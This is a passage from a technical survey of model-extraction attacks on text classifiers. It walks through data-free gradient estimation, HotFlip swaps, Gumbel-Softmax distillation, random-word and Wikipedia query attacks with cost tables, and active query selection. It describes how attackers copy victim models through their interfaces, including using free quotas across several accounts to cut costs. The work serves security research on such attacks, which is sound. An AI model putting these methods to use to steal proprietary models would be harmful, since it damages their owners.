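$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(f(G(z)),\hat f(G(z))\big)\big].$$

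Here $f$ and $\hat f$ are the outputs of the victim and the surrogate, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. *MAZE* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. It approximates the victim's logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms.

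To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with the generator's weights $\theta_G$. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G},\qquad x=G(z).$$

The attacker can compute the second factor, because the generator runs on the attacker's machine. The first depends on the victim's weights, so the attacker estimates it from finite differences. This means moving the image slightly in a random direction $u_i$, querying the victim again and measuring the change:

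$$\hat\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

Both papers use $\epsilon=0.001$. If a step of that size raises the disagreement from 2.000 to 2.004, the slope in that direction is 4. The factor $d$, the number of values in the image, corrects for the small share of the gradient that a single random direction captures. Averaging over $m$ directions makes the estimate less noisy.

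Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries, where $m$ is the number of directions. Kariyappa and colleagues normally used ten directions, so 11 of every 16 queries went into training the generator and only five directly into training the surrogate. Truong and colleagues used one direction, which reduced the generator's share to two of every seven queries.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Truong and colleagues' surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 95.5% for the victim. That is about 300 times as many queries as Krishna and colleagues used to copy their sentiment classifier. On images of house numbers, the surrogate reached 95.2% after two million queries, compared with 96.2% for the victim. Kariyappa and colleagues reported 89.9% on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, compared with 92.3% for their victim, but Truong and colleagues reached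 only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce that attack.

The estimated gradient can be very crude, but it has to point the right way. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attack the victim's true gradient, the surrogate's accuracy improved by only 3.8% on average. Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate's direction at random half the time, and their surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

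### No small changes to measure

With text, the attacker can't make the measurement, because a service that accepts sentences can't receive the embedding of "dull" shifted by 0.001 in some direction. Rounding the shifted embedding to the nearest word gives back the original sentence, so the victim returns the same answer and the estimated gradient is zero in every direction.

Here the problem is limited access to the victim. *MEGEX* (2021) points out that an attacker who had the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input could train the generator without estimating that gradient. But that paper concerns services that explain their predictions with gradients, and most text services return only a label and perhaps some probabilities.

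An attacker can still measure what happens when a whole word changes. The Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues does this using only the classifier's outputs. It blanks out each word in turn to see which ones matter most, then tries every candidate replacement for those words. It had the highest success rate in their comparison, but it needs a great many queries. The film reviews they used average 326 words. Changing five words, with 500 candidates for each, takes about

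$$326+5\times 500=2{,}826$$

queries for one review. Krishna and colleagues' budget of 67,349 would cover fewer than 24 reviews at that rate. The corresponding measurement for an image took Kariyappa and colleagues 11 queries, and Truong and colleagues two.

### Picking a word blocks the gradient

A text generator has a further problem that would remain even if the victim's weights were public. At each position, it scores every word in the vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score. Suppose "dull" scores 2.0 and "lively" 1.5. If training raises "lively" to 1.6, the output is still "dull" and the disagreement between the models doesn't change. The gradient of the disagreement with respect to the generator's weights is therefore zero, except at the point where "lively" overtakes "dull", where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

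*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty wherever a network has to make a discrete choice, such as in data compression or in models that attend to only part of their input. Sampling a word according to the scores doesn't help, because the gradient can't pass through the sampling step either.

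### Swapping whole words

One way to avoid rounding is to consider only changes that lead to real words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. They represent each position in the text by a long list with a 1 for the symbol that is present and a 0 for every other symbol. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

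$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}=(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i ,$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for word $b$, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the words' embeddings, and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The same formula works for any other output of the model, such as its "positive" score.

In the four-word example, replacing "dull" with "lively" scores $0.2\times0.2+1.4\times0.9=1.30$. "Danube" scores 0.96 and "slow" scores −0.26, so the method picks "lively". The sign step weighted both coordinates equally, although the second matters more than four times as much. The scores are still estimates, because the formula assumes that the slope measured at "dull" stays constant all the way to "lively". An attacker working on a surrogate can check the best few candidates by running the surrogate on them, which requires no queries to the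 target model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly applied this to single characters. By changing up to 10% of the characters, they made a news classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Swapping whole words was harder because a swap can change the correct label along with the classifier's, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review. They therefore required the new word to be the same part of speech and to have a very similar embedding, and they left very common words alone. With these restrictions, one or two swaps caused errors on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021), which generates sentences outside a classifier's intended range, uses similar restrictions.

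These restrictions matter much less for extraction, because the attacker trains on whatever label the victim returns for the altered review. If "good" has become "bad" and the victim returns "negative", the review and its new label are a usable training example. Even nonsensical text can be useful, since Krishna and colleagues copied classifiers fairly well with random strings of words. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may still prefer sensible text.

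Krishna and colleagues report in a footnote that their first experiments combined HotFlip with the kind of search used on images and had limited success. HotFlip seems like a workable replacement for the image method because it needs only the surrogate's gradient and its queries consist entirely of ordinary words. Krishna and colleagues give no accuracy figures, query budgets or tasks, so it is hard to know what went wrong.

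The discreteness of text may not be why HotFlip brought no great improvement. The image method it would replace also made poor copies of most of Kariyappa and colleagues' image classifiers. Some tasks also left little room for improvement. On SST-2, for example, Wikipedia sentences had already brought the surrogate to within 1.7 percentage points of the victim. The footnote is a reason to doubt that gradient-guided swaps help much, but it is weak evidence that image methods in general do not transfer to text.

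### Blending words so that the gradient gets through

More detailed evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. If the owner no longer has the original training data, for example because it consisted of medical records, the student needs invented inputs, much as a surrogate does. Unlike an attacker, however, the owner can inspect the teacher's internals.

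Several of these methods use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice of a single word with a weighted blend of all of them. If the generator gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, the word's weight in the blend is

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, so the word with the largest $\log\pi_i+g_i$ is a random draw from the generator's probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the largest weight dominates.

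Suppose the generator gives "dull" a probability of 50%, "lively" 30%, "slow" 15% and "Danube" 5%. Without the random numbers, a temperature of 0.5 gives "dull" a weight of 68% and "lively" 25%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives "dull" 99.4%. A small change in the generator now changes the weights a little, so the gradient is no longer zero. However, the blend is not a word, and Huijben and colleagues note that the resulting gradient estimates are biased.

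In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing*, Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues (2020) used this to build a text version of the disagreement game. The teacher was a BERT model with 340 million parameters, and the student had 11 million. They first trained the generator to imitate Wikipedia text, then to produce texts on which the teacher and student disagreed, with a penalty for straying too far from Wikipedia. The student trained on equal numbers of Wikipedia and generated texts.

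The table gives accuracy or F1, a related score, for six tasks. RTE, like MNLI, involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. QQP and MRPC involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QNLI whether a passage answers a question. The multiples are the amount of Wikipedia text relative to the size of the original training set.

| Task | Teacher | Student, real training data | Student, Wikipedia only (4×) | Student, Wikipedia (2×) plus generated | Student, Wikipedia (4×) plus generated |
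|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| MNLI | 86.6 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| QQP | 89.9 | 83.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| MRPC | 87.1 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| QNLI | 91.5 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 79.9 |

The students in the last column score 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than those trained on Wikipedia alone, but they were also trained on twice as many texts. The column before it is the fairer comparison because it uses the same total number of texts as Wikipedia alone. Its gains range from 0.1 to 1.7 points and average 0.9.

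The generator helped more when real data was scarce. With 200 real examples per class, adding the same number of generated texts raised the student's score from 62.8 to 71.2 on SST-2 and from 47.0 to 48.7 on MNLI.

Repetition in the generated texts hurt the student far more than lack of meaning did. With the initial training on Wikipedia and the penalty, the generator produced texts that were nonsense but varied. Without them, it repeated a few common words, and the student's score on MNLI fell to 56.3, well below the 62.5 from Wikipedia alone.

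A later method, *MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021), changes real sentences instead of writing new ones. It hides 30% of the words in each training sentence, and a generator fills the gaps with words that make the teacher and student disagree. The models receive the top-scoring word in each gap, and only the gradient calculation uses the blend of candidate words. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, keeps the inputs as real text. Some edits reverse the meaning, as when "a surprisingly faithful remake" in one review became "a surprisingly terrible remake", but this does no harm because the teacher labels the new version.

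The generator in MATE-KD is a pre-trained language model that could already fill gaps sensibly, so the paper also tested it without training it to find text on which the teacher and student disagree. That training added between 0.1 and 1.0 points on four tasks. On MNLI, the score was 84.1 with no generator, 85.3 with the pre-trained generator and 85.8 after the further training, so most of the gain there came from having varied sentences and less came from the gradient.

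Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer*, use Gumbel-Softmax to train a language model that rewrites general text into task-specific text. They train this generator to produce texts that the teacher classifies confidently, rather than texts on which the teacher and student disagree, and they add a second loss term to keep the classes balanced.

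### Skipping the words altogether

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, avoid the choice of words by never producing any. They start with a grid of random numbers in the shape of a sentence's embeddings and feed it directly into the teacher's later layers. They then adjust the grid to make the teacher more confident in a randomly chosen class $\hat y$:

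$$\min_{e}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(T'(e),\hat y\big),$$

where $e$ is the grid, $T'$ is the teacher without its embedding layer, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. They call this embedding guessing. A further term favours grids that the student finds difficult, as measured by how badly it predicts a hidden row from the others. The student then learns to match the teacher on the finished grids.

Ma and colleagues compared this with random words and with a generator adapted from image distillation, which searches for embeddings on which teacher and student disagree. The table gives accuracy for a six-layer student and a four-layer student. AG News and DBpedia are topic classification tasks, and IMDb is a sentiment classification task.

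| Training inputs | AG News (6 / 4 layers) | DBpedia (6 / 4 layers) | IMDb (6 / 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training texts | 94.1 / 93.8 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 87.0 / 85.9 |
| Random words | 85.4 / 78.5 | 93.9 / 77.3 | 77.1 / 67.6 |
| Disagreement generator | 88.4 / 81.1 | no better than random words | 78.1 / 70.4 |
| Embedding guessing | 90.4 / 88.2 | 98.2 / 94.1 | 79.8 / 77.2 |

Embedding guessing beat random words by up to 16.8 points, and the advantage was largest for the smaller student. But on AG News, which has four classes, a four-layer student trained on unadjusted random grids scored 25.1%, no better than chance. Adjusting the grids to suit the teacher raised that to 44.2%. Adding the embeddings of the two markers that normally start and end BERT's input gave the largest improvement, to 80.3%. Varying the length and choosing better starting values brought it to 87.4%. Evidently,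 the student doesn't learn much from an embedding grid unless the grid resembles BERT's normal input quite closely.

### Which of these methods could work through an interface

Krishna and colleagues point out that distillation methods of this kind assume full access to the teacher. How much access they need varies.

| Method | What it needs besides the teacher's or victim's answers |
|---|---|
| HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues), run on a surrogate | Nothing |
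| Greedy Attack (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Disagreement generator for text (Rashid and colleagues, 2020) | Gradients through the teacher |
| Gap-filling generator (*MATE-KD*) | Gradients through the teacher; its training texts |
| Rewriting generator (Bai and colleagues) | Gradients through the teacher; its internal representations |
| Embedding guessing (Ma and colleagues) | Gradients through the teacher; its internal representations, embedding table and layer weights; a way to submit embeddings |

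The entry for MATE-KD differs from the paper's description, which says the method needs only the teacher's output scores. Those scores are enough to train the student, but the generator's loss includes the teacher's output on the generated text, so computing the full gradient of that loss requires backpropagation through the teacher.

Embedding guessing is the hardest method for an attacker to use. The student in those experiments even started with some of the teacher's own layers. If the victim were a frozen public encoder with a private last layer, an attacker would have nearly everything the method needs, but could then solve for that layer with equations instead of guessing embeddings.

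The attacker cannot compute the gradient through the teacher to train the generators, but later image attacks do not need it. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), an attack called DisGUIDE trains its generator on the difference between the predictions of several surrogates. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes another attack, DFMS-HL, which works with hard labels. Its generator learns to imitate a set of artificial images of random shapes, and the surrogate's predictions help keep the classes balanced. Both attacks use gradients only through models that the attacker owns.

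The same idea could apply to text. A Gumbel-Softmax generator could look for sentences on which two surrogates disagree, and with a straight-through estimator the victim would receive only real words. The generator could also be trained with REINFORCE, which makes it more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. REINFORCE needs the score but no gradient through the victim, so the score could be the measured disagreement between victim and surrogate. Its gradient estimates are very noisy, as Huijben and colleagues note, so an attacker would need more queries.

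An attacker could in principle train a text generator through an ordinary interface, but the distillation results suggest that the gain would be modest. Ma and colleagues' adapted image generator could use the teacher's true gradients and did not have to produce words, advantages that an extraction attacker lacks. Where it helped, it beat random words by only 1.0 to 3.0 points, and it did not beat them on DBpedia. Ma and colleagues attribute the weak results to the generator's architecture, which was designed for images and handles long-range structure in sentences poorly, so a generator designed for text might do better.

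## Experiments with random words and encyclopedia sentences

An attacker can also skip the search for good queries. Krishna and colleagues sent victim models random strings of words, or Wikipedia sentences picked without regard to the task, and trained a surrogate on the outputs. Earlier large-scale attacks had needed at least a little sensible data related to the victim's task, but this one needed none. It used gradients only for the surrogate's ordinary training.

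The researchers built their own victim models by fine-tuning BERT-large, the larger of two public BERT models, on four datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI (inference between two sentences), SQuAD and BoolQ. In SQuAD, the model is given a paragraph and a question and marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. BoolQ also pairs a paragraph with a question, but the answer is yes or no.

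### Generating the queries

The random generator uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each SST-2 query, it takes the length of a real Wikipedia sentence and draws that many words from the list, each equally likely. One query was "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration", which the victim model rated 85.23% positive.

The Wikipedia generator picks a real sentence and replaces any word outside its 10,000-word list with a random word from the list, so many of its sentences are slightly garbled. In "The hamlet was established in Light", for example, "Light" presumably replaced a rarer place name. The victim model's output for that sentence was 99.99% positive.

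Tasks with two inputs needed extra rules, because two unrelated texts give the victim little basis for its output. For MNLI, the generator copies the first sentence (the premise) and replaces three words at random to make the second (the hypothesis). For SQuAD, it draws 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, puts a word such as "What" or "Where" in front and adds a question mark. BoolQ questions begin with words like "is" or "can" and have no question mark. The random paragraphs for SQuAD and BoolQ follow natural word frequencies, so "the" and "of" appear often.

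One question generated from a Wikipedia paragraph about a First World War evacuation was "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" The victim model's output was "Ottoman forces". Even this answer makes some sense, because the paragraph opens by mentioning the proximity of Ottoman forces.

### Results on four tasks

The table gives each model's score on real, held-out inputs, with its agreement with the victim in brackets. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "Ottoman forces" and a model marks only "forces", everything it marked is right but it found only half the answer, so the F1 is 0.67 (67 on the table's scale).

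| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1 | 90.1 (92.8) | 91.4 (94.9) | 91.3 (94.2) |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8 | 76.3 (80.4) | 77.8 (82.2) | 77.1 (80.9) |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115.01 | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) | – |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1 | did not converge | 66.8 (72.5) | 66.0 (73.0) |
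| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516.05 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 (84.7) | – |

On sentiment, the surrogate lost only 3 points of accuracy with random words. On MNLI, it lost 8.0 points with Wikipedia sentences and 9.5 with random words. The source of the text mattered much more on SQuAD, where the surrogate lost 4.5 points with real paragraphs and 11.5 with random ones.

Extraction worked poorly on BoolQ. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%, and the first Wikipedia surrogate beat that by less than 5 points. Using fifty times as many queries raised the score to 72.7%. Random words failed completely, and Krishna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: a yes or no answer carries little information about such a complex task, and the victim model was often wrong.

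Hiding the probabilities barely helped the victim. With hard labels, accuracy fell by 0.8 points at most, and on BoolQ agreement even rose slightly.

The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time. Google sold sentiment analysis but had no service for the other three tasks, so Krishna and colleagues extrapolated from the prices of similar services. They also note that an attacker could pay less by using the free quotas of several accounts.

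### Smaller and larger budgets

Krishna and colleagues repeated the attacks with query budgets from 0.1 to 10 times the size of the victim's training set. For comparison, they also trained victim models on a fraction of the real data.

| Task and training data | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, real data | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | – |
| SST-2, random words | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
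| SST-2, Wikipedia | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, real data | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | – |
| MNLI, random words | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| MNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD, real data | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – |
| SQuAD, random words | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD, Wikipedia | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 |

Random-word queries do much worse than queries from Wikipedia when the query budget is small. On SST-2, they trail by 13.7 points at the smallest budget and by 1.3 points at the full one. On SQuAD, even 876,000 random-word queries do slightly worse than 87,599 queries from Wikipedia.

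A model trained on a tenth of MNLI, about 39,000 real labelled pairs, reached 81.9%. The best surrogate scored 79.7% after nearly two million Wikipedia queries. An attacker who could collect and label a modest amount of real data for this task would therefore do better than one who queried the victim with invented pairs.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues later reran the Wikipedia attack on six kinds of pre-trained model, using the same kind for surrogate and victim. With at most 1,536 queries, the surrogates' accuracy on MNLI was between 32.0% and 37.5%, when guessing gets about 33%. On news topics, the same number of queries gave 84.9% to 90.1%, compared with about 95% for the victims. With 39,270 queries, five of the MNLI surrogates reached between 60% and 71%, but the sixth, the compact model ALBERT, was still at 40.6%. So the attack works with few queries on topics, and often on sentiment,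 but on inference it needs tens of thousands and can fail even then.

### How much the extra rules matter

The attack on MNLI depends on the rules for constructing paired inputs. Krishna and colleagues tried several ways of making a hypothesis from a Wikipedia premise.

| Hypothesis | Surrogate's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| An unrelated Wikipedia sentence | 52.0% |
| The premise with its words shuffled | 56.1% |
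| The premise with one word replaced | 72.8% |
| The premise with three words replaced | 76.0% |
| The premise with four words replaced | 76.5% |
| Three words replaced, frequent words only | 77.8% |

The victim model almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction" when the two sentences had too little in common, and usually predicted "entailment" when they contained the same words. Replacing a few words produced a mixture of all three labels, which the surrogate needs to learn to distinguish them.

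Question-like wording also mattered for SQuAD. Leaving out the opening question word and the question mark lowered the surrogate's F1 from 79.1 to 71.0 with random paragraphs, and from 86.1 to 81.7 with real ones. Drawing words with equal probability instead of according to their natural frequency lowered F1 by another 8 points in a similar comparison.

An attacker without real data couldn't have made these comparisons, because they involve testing each surrogate on the kind of input the victim handles. The published results may therefore be slightly better than such an attacker could expect. The difference is probably small for MNLI, since neighbouring rules scored within a point or two of each other, and an attacker wouldn't need test data to notice that the victim kept giving the same answer.

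### Why nonsense works as well as it does

Many text classifiers rely heavily on individual words. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each of a set of inputs that BERT-type models had classified correctly. On SST-2, 84.0% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with the 50% expected from a model that depended entirely on word order. They also found that the sentiment of one prominent word predicts the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time.

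The surrogate can therefore still learn something about "thrilling" from a random string that contains it. If the strings average 20 words, each of the 10,000 words appears about 135 times in 67,349 queries, with different surrounding words each time. With a tenth as many queries, each word appears only about 13 times, which may be why random words did so poorly in that setting.

For paired inputs, Pham and colleagues found that parts of the network specialise in detecting words that the two texts share. Copying most of the premise into the hypothesis gives these parts shared words to detect. The models kept 89.4% of their correct predictions on QNLI, where the question and the passage often share words, and 75.7% on RTE, the task in the study most like MNLI. This roughly fits the larger losses on MNLI.

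Their one exception was a test of whether a sentence is grammatical. After shuffling, the models labeled most sentences unacceptable, and accuracy fell to 50.7%. Random strings would presumably get the same label nearly every time, so this attack should fail on a grammar checker.

Krishna and Papernot (2020) note in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, a blog post about the attack, that random inputs had proved a very inefficient way to copy image classifiers. Unlike a random word, a random pixel has no meaning on its own. They suggest that attackers might do better on images by randomly assembling small patches of real photographs.

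The surrogate's score on MNLI depended on which words the attacker used. When Krishna and colleagues built random queries from MNLI's own vocabulary, the surrogate reached 78.1%, compared with 74.6% when the premises came from the full Wikipedia vocabulary and 77.8% with Wikipedia sentences. An attacker wouldn't normally have the victim's vocabulary, but the result suggests that for this task random queries made from suitable words work about as well as real sentences.

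Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, found a more extreme case when they repeated the random-word attack on an MNLI classifier using words from COVID-19 research papers, such as "RNA" and "respiratory". Their surrogate's accuracy fell from 78.6% to chance. The victim may have given almost every query the same label, but they don't report which labels it gave.

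They also offer an explanation based on embeddings. They measured how close 1,000 nonsense inputs and 1,000 real ones came to MNLI's training data inside a pre-trained model, and the two sets of distances overlapped. This is weak support for the idea that the model can't distinguish the two, because a single distance discards most of the information in an embedding. A detector that Krishna and colleagues trained on their victim model's internal representations separated real inputs from nonsense about 99% of the time.

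### When victims disagree with one another

A victim must answer even nonsensical questions, and those answers may depend on randomness in its training. To test this, Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims with the same data and settings but different random seeds. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. The table shows how closely their answers matched one another on three kinds of question, and how closely each surrogate's answers matched the victim's.

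| Kind of question | Separately trained victims | Victim and Wikipedia surrogate | Victim and random-word surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, held out from training | 90.4 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| Wikipedia | 53.0 | 59.2 | – |
| Random words | 41.2 | – | 50.5 |

The surrogates learned little about how this particular victim handles nonsensical questions. The Wikipedia surrogate was trained on the victim's answers to 87,599 such questions. On new ones, its agreement with the victim was only 6 points higher than that of another victim model, which had not been trained on any questions of this kind. This matters only to an attacker who needs the surrogate to match the victim on nonsensical inputs too.

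The researchers also ranked queries by how well the five victims agreed on the answer. They sorted a pool ten times the size of the SQuAD training set this way, then trained surrogates on subsets of equal size. The high-agreement queries consistently produced better surrogates than a random subset, and the low-agreement ones produced much worse surrogates, especially when the subsets were small. Krishna and Papernot suspect that the high-agreement queries are closer to real data. Answers shared by all five victims may also reflect what they learned from SQuAD, while answers that change with the seed may be mostly noise.

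This can't be used as an attack as it stands, because the attacker would need several versions of the victim and would have to send them the whole pool before filtering it. Several surrogates might replace the victims, but Krishna and colleagues left that for future work.

This result suggests a problem with methods that search for sentences on which the victim and surrogate disagree. The surrogate can learn from a disagreement about a sensible sentence, but if the sentence is nonsensical, another copy of the victim might well have disagreed with the victim too. A search that produces nonsensical sentences could therefore collect mostly noise, which might be one reason why the early experiments with HotFlip had limited success. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

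### Can people make sense of the queries?

Some of the nonsense questions might have a hidden logic that people can follow. To test this, Krishna and colleagues gave graduate students 20 questions from the Wikipedia set and 20 from the random set, all questions on which the five victim models had given the same answer, along with 20 real SQuAD questions. Three people answered each set.

People answering real questions matched the correct answer in 46 of 60 attempts. On nonsense questions, they matched the victim models' answer in 14 of 60 attempts with Wikipedia paragraphs and 13 of 60 with random ones. In interviews, they said they had looked for a name or phrase, such as "Ottoman forces", close to words from the question. This strategy accounts for some of the victims' answers, but most remained unexplained even though five models had agreed on them. The samples are small, so the figures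 are only rough.

### What the attacker's own model contributes

Since the queries contain so little real language, the surrogate's knowledge of language must come from somewhere else. Krishna and colleagues tested this with QANet, a question-answering network that starts with random weights. They ran it with and without GloVe, a public set of single-word embeddings. They also tried XLNet, a stronger pre-trained model than BERT. The victim was always BERT, and the scores below are F1 on real SQuAD questions.

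| Training data | XLNet | BERT | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions and answers | 92.8 | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Wikipedia queries, victim's answers | 89.2 | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random queries, victim's answers | 80.9 | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

Replacing real questions with Wikipedia queries lowered BERT's score by 4.5 points and that of QANet with GloVe by 20.7. QANet scored 79.5 when it trained on the victim's answers to the original questions, so its drop came from the nonsensical queries rather than the victim's answers. QANet is far smaller than BERT and has a different design, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pre-training. A randomly initialized BERT would have been a cleaner control.

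Starting the surrogate from a better model also matters more than starting it from one that matches the victim. When the victim was a smaller BERT model, a BERT-large surrogate reached 76.3% accuracy on MNLI, and a surrogate of the victim's size reached 75.7%. Keskar and colleagues saw a bigger effect with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more extensive pre-training. They used random words and hard labels to copy a RoBERTa-large classifier that had 90.6% accuracy on MNLI. The surrogate reached 84.3% when it started from RoBERTa-large and 74.8% when it started from the smaller RoBERTa-base.

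They then built the surrogate from a model pre-trained on about 100 languages. The victim was an English-only model and the queries were English gibberish, but the surrogate could do the task in other languages too. It scored 77.0% in English, 71.8% in Spanish and 60.3% in Urdu, its weakest language. The surrogate learned the task from the victim, but its ability in other languages must have come from the attacker's pre-trained model.

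Keskar and colleagues also trained their surrogate further on 5% of the labelled MNLI examples, which raised its English score from 77.0% to 86.2%. It's unclear how much the stolen answers contributed to the higher score, because the paper doesn't report the same model's score when trained on the 5% alone. In the earlier experiments, a model trained only on a tenth of MNLI beat every surrogate.

All these victim models date from 2019 and 2020. The experiments showed that an attacker needs neither gradients nor task data to make a useful copy of a fine-tuned text classifier, but they used large query budgets. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used a few hundred queries at a time and reported in a footnote that random words did not work well. Their smallest attack on an SST-2 classifier used 201 queries. If each query were a random string of 20 words, about two thirds of a 10,000-word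 vocabulary would never appear.

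## Experiments with sentences selected from public text

An attacker who only selects sentences from a public collection never has to turn an embedding back into words, because every sentence is already valid text. Krishna and colleagues sent randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences. Later researchers tried to choose better sentences, often using far fewer queries.

The ideal choice is easy to write down. Given a pool $P$ and a budget of $B$ queries, the attacker wants the subset

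$$S^*=\arg\max_{S\subset P,\;|S|=B}\text{Agreement}(f,\hat f_S,D),$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the surrogate trained on the victim's answers to $S$, and $D$ is a set of texts from the victim's task. The attacker usually has no such texts, and would need the victim's answers to the whole pool before knowing which ones to ask for. Each method therefore replaces agreement with something the attacker can measure for free, such as how unsure the surrogate is about a sentence.

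### Letting the surrogate choose the next batch

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, developed the attack in rounds that they had proposed a year earlier. The random first batch uses a tenth of the budget, and after every batch the attacker trains a new surrogate from scratch on all the answers so far. To pick the later batches from the surrogate's probabilities, they tested two rules on text. The uncertainty rule picks the sentences with the highest entropy,

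$$H(x)=-\sum_k q_k(x)\log q_k(x),$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $k$. A sentence that the surrogate rates 55% positive has an entropy of 0.69, and one that it rates 95% positive has an entropy of 0.20.

The K-center rule looks for variety instead. It repeatedly picks the sentence whose probabilities are farthest from those of any sentence already chosen:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in P\setminus S}\;\min_{x'\in S}\;\lVert q(x)-q(x')\rVert^2 .$$

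Suppose the victim has labelled two sentences, which the surrogate rates 90% and 20% positive. Four candidates are rated 55%, 52%, 85% and 2%, and the attacker can send two of them. The uncertainty rule picks the sentences rated 52% and 55%. The K-center rule also picks the one rated 55%, but 52% is then too close to it, so the rule picks the one rated 2% instead. The K-center rule provides limited variety because it compares the surrogate's outputs, not the texts. If a sentence about a battle and one about a song are both rated 55%, the rule treats them as duplicates.

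Pal and colleagues also tried a rule for images based on how much an image must be altered before the surrogate labels it differently. They did not use this rule for text because it was hard to adapt.

The pool consisted of 89,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The victims were small convolutional networks that returned only hard labels, for three tasks: MR (sentiment of single sentences from film reviews), IMDb and AG News. The surrogates had the same design but learned their word embeddings from scratch, so they started with no knowledge of language. The table shows the surrogates' agreement with the victims.

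| Task | Selection rule | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Random | 76.5 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| MR | Uncertainty | 77.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| MR | K-center | 77.1 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| IMDb | Random | 71.7 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| IMDb | Uncertainty | 73.5 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| IMDb | K-center | 77.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
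| AG News | Random | 74.5 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| AG News | Uncertainty | 75.5 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| AG News | K-center | 75.9 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

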